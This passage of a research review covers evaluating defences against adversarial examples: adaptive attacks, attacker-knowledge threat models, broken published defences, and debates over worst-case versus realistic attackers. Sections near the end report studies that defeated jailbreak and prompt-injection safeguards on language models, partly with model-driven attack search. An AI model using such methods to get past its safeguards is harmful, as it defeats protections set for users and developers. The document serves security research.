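| The designers' white-box attack | 80% |
| Images developed on a different network | 67% |
| White-box attack with a smooth approximation of the encoding | 30% |

The second attack did not use the defended network, yet it reduced accuracy more than the designers' white-box attack. By the argument above, a white-box attacker could reduce accuracy to 67% or less, so the 80% figure could not be the worst case. The third attack reduced accuracy below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The defence had made the network weaker because the designers had trained it on images from an attack that did not work well.

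This case also shows a problem with the 2017 testing order. A tester who followed it strictly would see the white-box attack fail and skip the lower-knowledge attack that exposed the error.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists other signs of a faulty attack. For example, random guessing may find successful inputs that the gradient search missed, or a larger modification budget may not increase success. In the 2013 PDF study, gradient descent stalled on neural networks for a related reason.

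The paper also defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and obeys only the limits in the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker does not need perfect knowledge. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive attackers without white-box access, to find out whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker might still stop a weaker one.

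### Rules for testing a defence, 2019

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier studies, published a guide to testing defences. They advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own work. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because those attacks were developed against older defences. A defence trained on one attack also needs to be tested against others, since it may have learned to resist only that one, as happened with PDFrate's vaccination.

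The guide turns the rule about weak and strong attackers into a routine check. Evaluators should run gradient-free attacks and attacks developed on a similar model, and confirm that both succeed less often than white-box attacks. If either does not, evaluators should examine the inputs on which only the weaker attack succeeded and find out why the stronger one failed.

The guide also rejects the zero-knowledge test as evidence of security, calling resistance to an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". According to the guide, Carlini and Wagner had used the test only to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker. They regretted not making that clear, and asked researchers not to cite their 2017 paper in support of the test. The test can still save effort, since a detector that fails it needs no further testing.

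A designer may keep some information secret, but according to the guide, a good secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out from the system's answers. Fresh random numbers for each classification meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker could find it by comparing the actual output with the expected one. By this standard, a spam filter's trained weights are a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the filter, and Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 how to learn about them through queries.

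Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist cannot certify a defence, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. They prefer mathematical proofs of robustness where these are possible. Such a proof covers every attack within the modification budget, whatever the attacker knows. But it usually applies only to the specific inputs checked, and designers could often prove far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to offer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) found that provable defences were still less robust than adversarial training.

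### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests, 2020

Designers took much of this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and defeated every one at least partly.

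The researchers chose these defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate of all defences. Their attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero, but they showed that the published tests had overstated each defence's robustness. The researchers needed no new techniques. Nearly all of the published tests had included an adaptive attack, but the designers had often reused one that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

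Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen, blends each image with several others before classifying it and averages the answers. Its designers reported that an adversarially trained network using the defence had 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% against an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues called the small gap a red flag, since knowing about a defence should normally help an attacker much more. The designers' adaptive attack had averaged the results of several failed attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

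Other mistakes were harder to notice. One defence, whose evaluation otherwise seemed sound, used a separate detector for each class of image. Its designers tested it with an attack that wasted part of its modification budget by trying to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it needed to fool only the one for the class the network reported. With a corrected objective and 5% false positives, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

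A third defence looked for images on which the network was unusually confident or unusually sensitive to noise, and reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used perfect knowledge of the defence to defeat it by mimicry, as in the attack that transplanted code in Android apps. They picked an unmodified image from another class and altered the attack image until the network gave the two similar scores. The defence then detected 10% to 17% of the attack images, depending on the version, and none once the attack also allowed for the noise.

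Tramèr and colleagues also caution against relying on surrogates. They say that even the best attacks developed on a surrogate usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The 98% success against Grosse and colleagues' detector does not contradict this, because Carlini and Wagner let that attacker make much larger changes.

### Whether software can design the attacks

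Tramèr and colleagues argue that no program can reliably find the right attack for every defence, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, then the leading automated tool, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. It succeeded only partly against two of those four, while their own attacks broke both completely.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that combines components of earlier adaptive attacks to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful inputs than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. A program can therefore do part of the work of adapting an attack to a defence. This does not refute Tramèr and colleagues' argument, because a new defence could still require a component that the tool lacks.

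### Safeguards on language models, 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to safeguards on large language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone else plants text that redirects the model away from what its user wants. Designers often tested the safeguards on fixed collections of old attacks, which is equivalent to testing against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

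The study defines three levels of access to the model:

- White-box: the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can submit any input and see the scores or probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- Black-box with output only: the attacker can submit any input but sees only the final text or label.

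At every level, the attacker also has a large amount of computing power. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. They mainly used each defence's original tests, so the figures do not show which defence is strongest. Their three attacker levels describe only what the attacker can see of the model. Unlike Carlini and Wagner in 2017, they did not have a separate level for an attacker unaware of the defence, because they wanted every attack to take the defence into account.

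## Choosing the attacker: worst case or likely case, 2018 to 2026

Nasr and colleagues gave their simulated attackers a large amount of computing power, whether or not real attackers were likely to have it. Other researchers want evaluators to start from what attackers actually do, and think many published tests assume far too much. The disagreement is mostly about which result a defender should act on, and few of these researchers dispute the experiments themselves.

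### Kerckhoffs's principle and the upper bound

Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should need to stay secret, comes from a list of requirements for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Many people have to know how a cipher system works, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace the whole system.

A classifier has no obvious key. Its trained parameters are the nearest equivalent, but a surrogate classifier that is almost correct can be good enough for evasion, while an almost correct cryptographic key decrypts nothing. Parameters are also harder to replace than a key, which a defender can pick at random, because retraining on similar data tends to give a similar classifier. Even retraining PDFrate on a new set of data did little, on its own, to protect it from files prepared for the older version. People who apply the principle strictly therefore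 treat the parameters as public and test a perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker. Testing a limited-knowledge (LK) attacker means treating the parameters as the key.

Another argument for PK tests is that they bound the damage any less-informed attacker with the same abilities could do. One test then covers many attackers, including some the evaluator has not thought of. NIST gives a similar reason for white-box tests but concedes that they rest on very strong assumptions. If the attack used in the test is weak, the bound can be too low, as the broken defences of 2018 and 2020 showed.

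PK results are also easier to compare. An LK result depends on which surrogate the evaluator trained and on what data, so two evaluators can get different figures for the same detector.

### How secrets leak

Secrecy may also fail without anyone noticing. When a detector runs on customers' own computers, its parameters are stored there too, and a determined attacker can extract them. Information can also leak through a system's answers.

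*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, the information some systems provide about why they reached a decision. One type of explanation is the gradient of the score, which for a linear classifier is the weight vector w, so one answer reveals every weight. If Drebin's operator offered such explanations, a single query would let an LK attacker rank all the features as accurately as a PK attacker. A single gradient reveals less about a neural network, but still a lot. In one of the reviewed studies, by Milli and colleagues, a copy of a digit-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

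Attackers can also pool what they learn. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends a model many queries to find one evasive input, then discards the other answers. Someone else could use those answers to train a surrogate model, so the two have a reason to trade them or split the cost. A group of customers can therefore learn more than a per-customer query limit allows any one of them to learn.

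### Whether the standard tests describe anyone

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined research on defences against small changes to inputs, most of it about images. They found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by a small mathematical distance, and tries to make the classifier err.

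They then looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because viewers are happy to cooperate. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They argued that malware authors were unlikely to start from a randomly chosen malicious file or limit themselves to a few changes in the defender's feature space, since malware authors can rewrite or encrypt their code.

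This criticism is mainly about what attackers can change rather than what they know, and it does not imply that the usual tests are too harsh. A PK test with a small modification budget assumes an attacker who knows improbably much but can change improbably little, so it gives a worst case only for that budget. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had given realistic reasons for the limits it placed on attackers.

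Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before they see the defence, their inputs follow a fixed distribution, and a defender can collect samples and train on them. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 might have been useful then. If attackers can study the finished defence, there is no fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues accept the reasoning behind the upper bound, and call it "hardness inversion" when a strictly stronger attacker appears to do worse. But they complain that researchers rarely explain why the attacker they chose matters to anyone's security, and ask for at least one motivating example for each set of rules.

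### What real attackers have been seen to do

At a research seminar in 2022, participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Several researchers who attended then looked for evidence and published the results in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Its authors came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from a deep-learning detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In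 a small subset of the others, they found low-effort tricks that attackers had known for decades.

A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The system does not respond instantly, and a spammer may never learn which layer caught a message. An evaluator who tests only the model gives the attacker a much clearer view than a spammer on Facebook has.

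The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams disguised phishing pages from a detector they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on attack algorithms. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which would rank these two teams correctly for the contest but leave out the time their members spent.

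Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. The group wants threat models to include both, because attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort, and defenders deal with the most likely threats first. They also argue that a defence that works only against limited-knowledge attackers has value, since such attackers are more common.

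Their evidence shows that simple methods often succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone uses advanced ones. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. An attacker who used gradients well would push the score far into the legitimate range, as the 2013 PDF attack did, so the page would be missing from the sample. An incident database has a similar gap, because attacks that nobody notices are not reported. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients and that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

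*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients, and it is not designed to answer queries from them, so the most practical attack is to make blind changes that require no gradients or queries. However, the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim about real attackers, so it is not independent evidence for that claim.

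### What practitioners report

Researchers can also find out what attackers could know by asking the people who run the systems. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, and reported the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). The anonymous questionnaire asked, among other things, whether outsiders could obtain the model, submit inputs, and see the outputs.

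Outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs in 4.1% of cases, which the researchers treat as the conditions for white-box evasion. In another 34.6%, outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model. The researchers also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
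|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Researchers had mostly studied the query range that practitioners reported least often. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where operators allow more. The last three ranges together account for 24.1% of respondents. Some newer attacks, such as DroidBreaker, need very few queries.

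These figures describe industrial AI in general, and only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. Almost half said outsiders could not query their model, but a malware or spam filter has to accept files and messages from strangers. The 4.1% is the share of systems whose operators knowingly allow access, not the probability that a model will leak. Grosse and colleagues say the real threat may be higher, because respondents could report only the routes they knew about. They estimate a margin of error of about 6%, and their sample was skewed towards Europe and North America.

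Two other findings suggest that operators should not count on attackers continuing to lack access. Respondents who knew more about AI security restricted access no more than others did, so much of the secrecy may be accidental. Also, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker may be able to obtain the same base model. In the 2026 deepfake study, one of the attacks was considerably more successful when the surrogate had the same initial training data as the target.

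An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found slightly more concern about poisoning than about evasion, although the answers varied widely. When researchers asked practitioners whether they secured their models, a typical reply was "Why do so?"

### Replies from the worst-case side

Whether attackers compute gradients may matter less than the slogan suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, measures the effect and keeps the best result. The paper assumes that this attacker otherwise works like its own gradient-based one. If so, evaluators can use gradients to quickly find weaknesses that attackers could find more slowly without them. But random search needs some way to measure progress, which a system like Facebook's may not provide.

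The economic argument can also support worst-case testing. If attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, they have no reason to try anything harder while old tricks succeed. Their present behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once a better detector had stopped those tricks. Grosse and colleagues, who otherwise want more realistic threat models, similarly advise against basing a security assessment on query limits, because an operator can change them at any time.

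The likely-case side has the stronger argument about priorities. A company whose filter fails against pages that merely look unfamiliar should probably fix that before it worries about stolen parameters. This argument supports running the simple tests first, but it doesn't address what happens after a leak.

### Describing knowledge more exactly

Researchers need to say exactly what their attacker knows, whether they test against the worst case or the likely case, because "white-box" and "grey-box" are used too inconsistently to help. NIST's current taxonomy, AI 100-2 (March 2025), includes the training data in white-box knowledge. Under that definition, the perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker of the 2013 PDF study would be grey-box.

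The NIST taxonomy usefully separates what an attacker can do from what it knows. It lists query access as a capability, alongside control over training data, test inputs, labels, source code and the model itself. Its white-box case includes knowledge of any defence. For the many attackers between white-box and black-box, it refers readers to the FAIL model of 2018.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum went further in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), representing each piece of information as an oracle, an imaginary device that the attacker can consult. The four categories of oracle cover the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. One oracle ranks above another if an attacker with the first can feasibly compute everything the second would reveal. The trained parameters rank above the model's scores because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores. Scores rank above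 labels because the highest score gives the label. A network's design and its scores are not ranked against each other because neither reveals the other.

Two attackers can also be impossible to rank by overall knowledge, when each has information that the other cannot work out. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give the example of Madry and colleagues' tests of adversarial training. One attacker had the network's parameters but neither the training data nor the training procedure. Another had the data, the procedure, the network's design and its scores, but not its parameters.

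Taken literally, the ordering does not even rank all five levels in the 2017 Android study, because the LK attacker there had surrogate data that the PK attacker lacked. But the ordering compares only the information attackers have, regardless of how useful it is for a given attack. A fixed classifier's parameters determine how it classifies every possible input, so extra data can help a PK attacker search faster but cannot create new evasive inputs. An LK attacker, by contrast, needs data to build a surrogate.

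The published results broadly fit this account. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to 20. For networks without a defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the papers reported these average success rates:

| What the attacker had | Success |
|---|---|
| Training data, training procedure and a list of possible designs (three attacks) | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% |
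| Scores from queries | 98.5% |
| Labels from queries | 99.5% |
| Parameters (four attacks) | 97.1% to 100% |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks through a surrogate may be easier than people thought, provided the attacker has good data. But information about data and training made little difference to white-box attacks. They also noticed that most surrogate attacks used the target's training procedure, although this was not listed as an assumption. No attacker in the papers they gathered had any information about a defence.

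The comparison is fairly rough because it takes each figure from the original paper, and the papers used different networks and modification budgets. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also excluded a fourth surrogate attack, which had few reported results and succeeded only 19.1% of the time. There is even less evidence on defended networks. On a collection of small photographs, one surrogate attack averaged 42.5% against five defended networks, while the best white-box attack averaged 42.1% against a largely different set. The one network trained with Madry and colleagues' method misclassified 21.6% of images under the surrogate attack, compared with 12.9% of unmodified images.

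The two surveys from 2026 add details that the oracles leave in the background. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack setting by six items:

- the attacker's goal
- knowledge of the model
- the predictions the system returns
- how the attacker obtains explanations, if at all
- other data the attacker has
- the number of queries, and whether each can depend on earlier answers

The most important distinction is between the second item and the third and fourth. An attacker who receives gradients but never sees the parameters is called "black-box" in many papers, although for a linear model gradients and parameters provide nearly the same information. To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, they advise comparing attacks with and without it while holding everything else fixed. Many studies also change the attack method, so their results cannot isolate the explanation's effect.

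Duddu and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge as a matter of degree. They ask how much the attacker's data overlaps with the training data, how similar the two distributions are, and how closely the surrogate matches the target in behavior and design. If we know only that the attacker has surrogate data, that data could be a random half of the target's own collection, as in the Android study, or files from an unrelated source.

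A threat model can be precise without describing a realistic attacker. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) graded 85 papers about AI agent security on a scale from 0 to 5. The papers averaged 4.1 for the clarity of their threat models and 2.9 for applicability to the real world.

### What each attacker is for

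An evaluator does not have to pick one attacker. Each level answers a different question about the same detector:

| Attacker | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero-effort | How much unmodified malware does the detector catch? |
| Mimicry | What can an outsider do with sample files and knowledge of the features? |
| LK | How well does the detector hold up while its parameters stay secret? |
| PK | How much damage could any attacker do with this budget? |

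Suppose a detector catches 85% of malware under a mimicry attack, 70% under a limited-knowledge attack and 20% under a perfect-knowledge attack, all with the same attack budget and false positive rate. If the detector's parameters leak, detection falls from 70% to 20%, so 50 points of its performance depend on secrecy.

Let q be the probability that the parameters have leaked by the time of a given attack, and assume that the attacker would otherwise be at the LK level. The expected detection rate, in percent, is

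(1 − q) × 70 + q × 20 = 70 − 50q

With a 10% chance of a leak, the expected rate is 65%, and with a 40% chance it is 50%. The formula can also help choose between detectors. Suppose a hardened alternative catches 60% under LK and 45% under PK, so its expected rate is 60 − 15q. The two rates are equal when 10 = 35q, or q ≈ 0.29, so the hardened detector is better on average only if the probability of a leak is higher than that.

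Nobody has measured q for real detectors, and it probably isn't independent of the gap, because attackers have reason to work harder to steal the parameters when they would gain more from them. The average can also mislead. With q at 10%, the 65% average combines a detection rate of 70% before a leak with one of 20% afterwards. If attackers share what they have stolen, the drop affects many attacks at once. Retraining helps only if the new classifier differs enough from the old one.

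The measured rates are also uncertain. A better LK attack might lower the 70% to 50% and shrink the gap, while a better PK attack might lower the 20% to 5% and widen it. If an evaluator has put much more work into one attack than the other, the gap partly reflects that difference in effort.

The weight to give the PK figure depends on how much harm a miss does. A spam filter faces millions of messages from many senders, most of them poorly informed, and its operator can tolerate some misses, so the average over likely attackers is a sensible guide. A hospital that expects a few skilled intruders, any one of whom needs to succeed only once, has more reason to plan for 20%.

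### AI systems that build attacks

A common argument for the likely case is that few people will attempt advanced attacks because they take expertise and time. AI systems could weaken that argument if they can do the work themselves.

In two of the four kinds of attack that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025, a language model did much of the work of devising the attacks. One was a search in which the model proposed variations on earlier attempts and an algorithm kept the most promising. In the other, the model suggested attacks, received a score for each, and learned from the scores. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions. A fixed set of old attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time.

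People still did better in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario in which the researchers compared them with fixed attacks. Because the researchers chose which method to use against each defence, their results show that software can adapt its attempts to a defence by trial and error, but not that it can study an unfamiliar defence and design a suitable attack without help. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the advantage people had in 2025 is a poor guide to what the models can do now.

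An AI system that knows a detector's features but not its parameters is still an LK or mimicry attacker, however skilled it is, but it may train a better surrogate, waste fewer queries and try more ideas than the person using it could. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep the knowledge levels but stop assuming that a poorly informed attacker is also unskilled. In the invented case, the mimicry and LK figures of 85% and 70% are most likely to fall as such help becomes cheap, because a PK test already models an expert attacker. Costs based on human working time, which Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to measure, will also need frequent revision.

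### What a report of an evaluation should state

A reader can judge a detection rate under attack, and compare it with others, if the report states:

- **Goal:** what counts as success, and whether the evaluator checked that the modified file still works.
- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker has the features, the training data, the training procedure, the trained parameters and the details of any defence, with a separate answer for each.
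- **Surrogate data:** where it came from, how much there was, and whether it overlaps with the training data or the files under attack.
- **Interface:** whether the system returns labels, scores or explanations, how many queries the attacker may make, and whether later queries can depend on earlier answers.
- **Changes:** what the attacker can alter, the modification budget, and whether the test used feature vectors or real files.
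- **Baseline:** the detection rate on unmodified malware and the false positive rate, with the same threshold as in the attacks.
- **Attacks:** every method tried at each level, how the evaluator adapted it to the defence, and the share of files that evaded detection by at least one method.
- **Effort:** the computing time, the hours people spent and any AI system that helped.
- **Secrets:** what the result assumes the attacker cannot find out, how that information might leak, and how quickly the operator could replace it.
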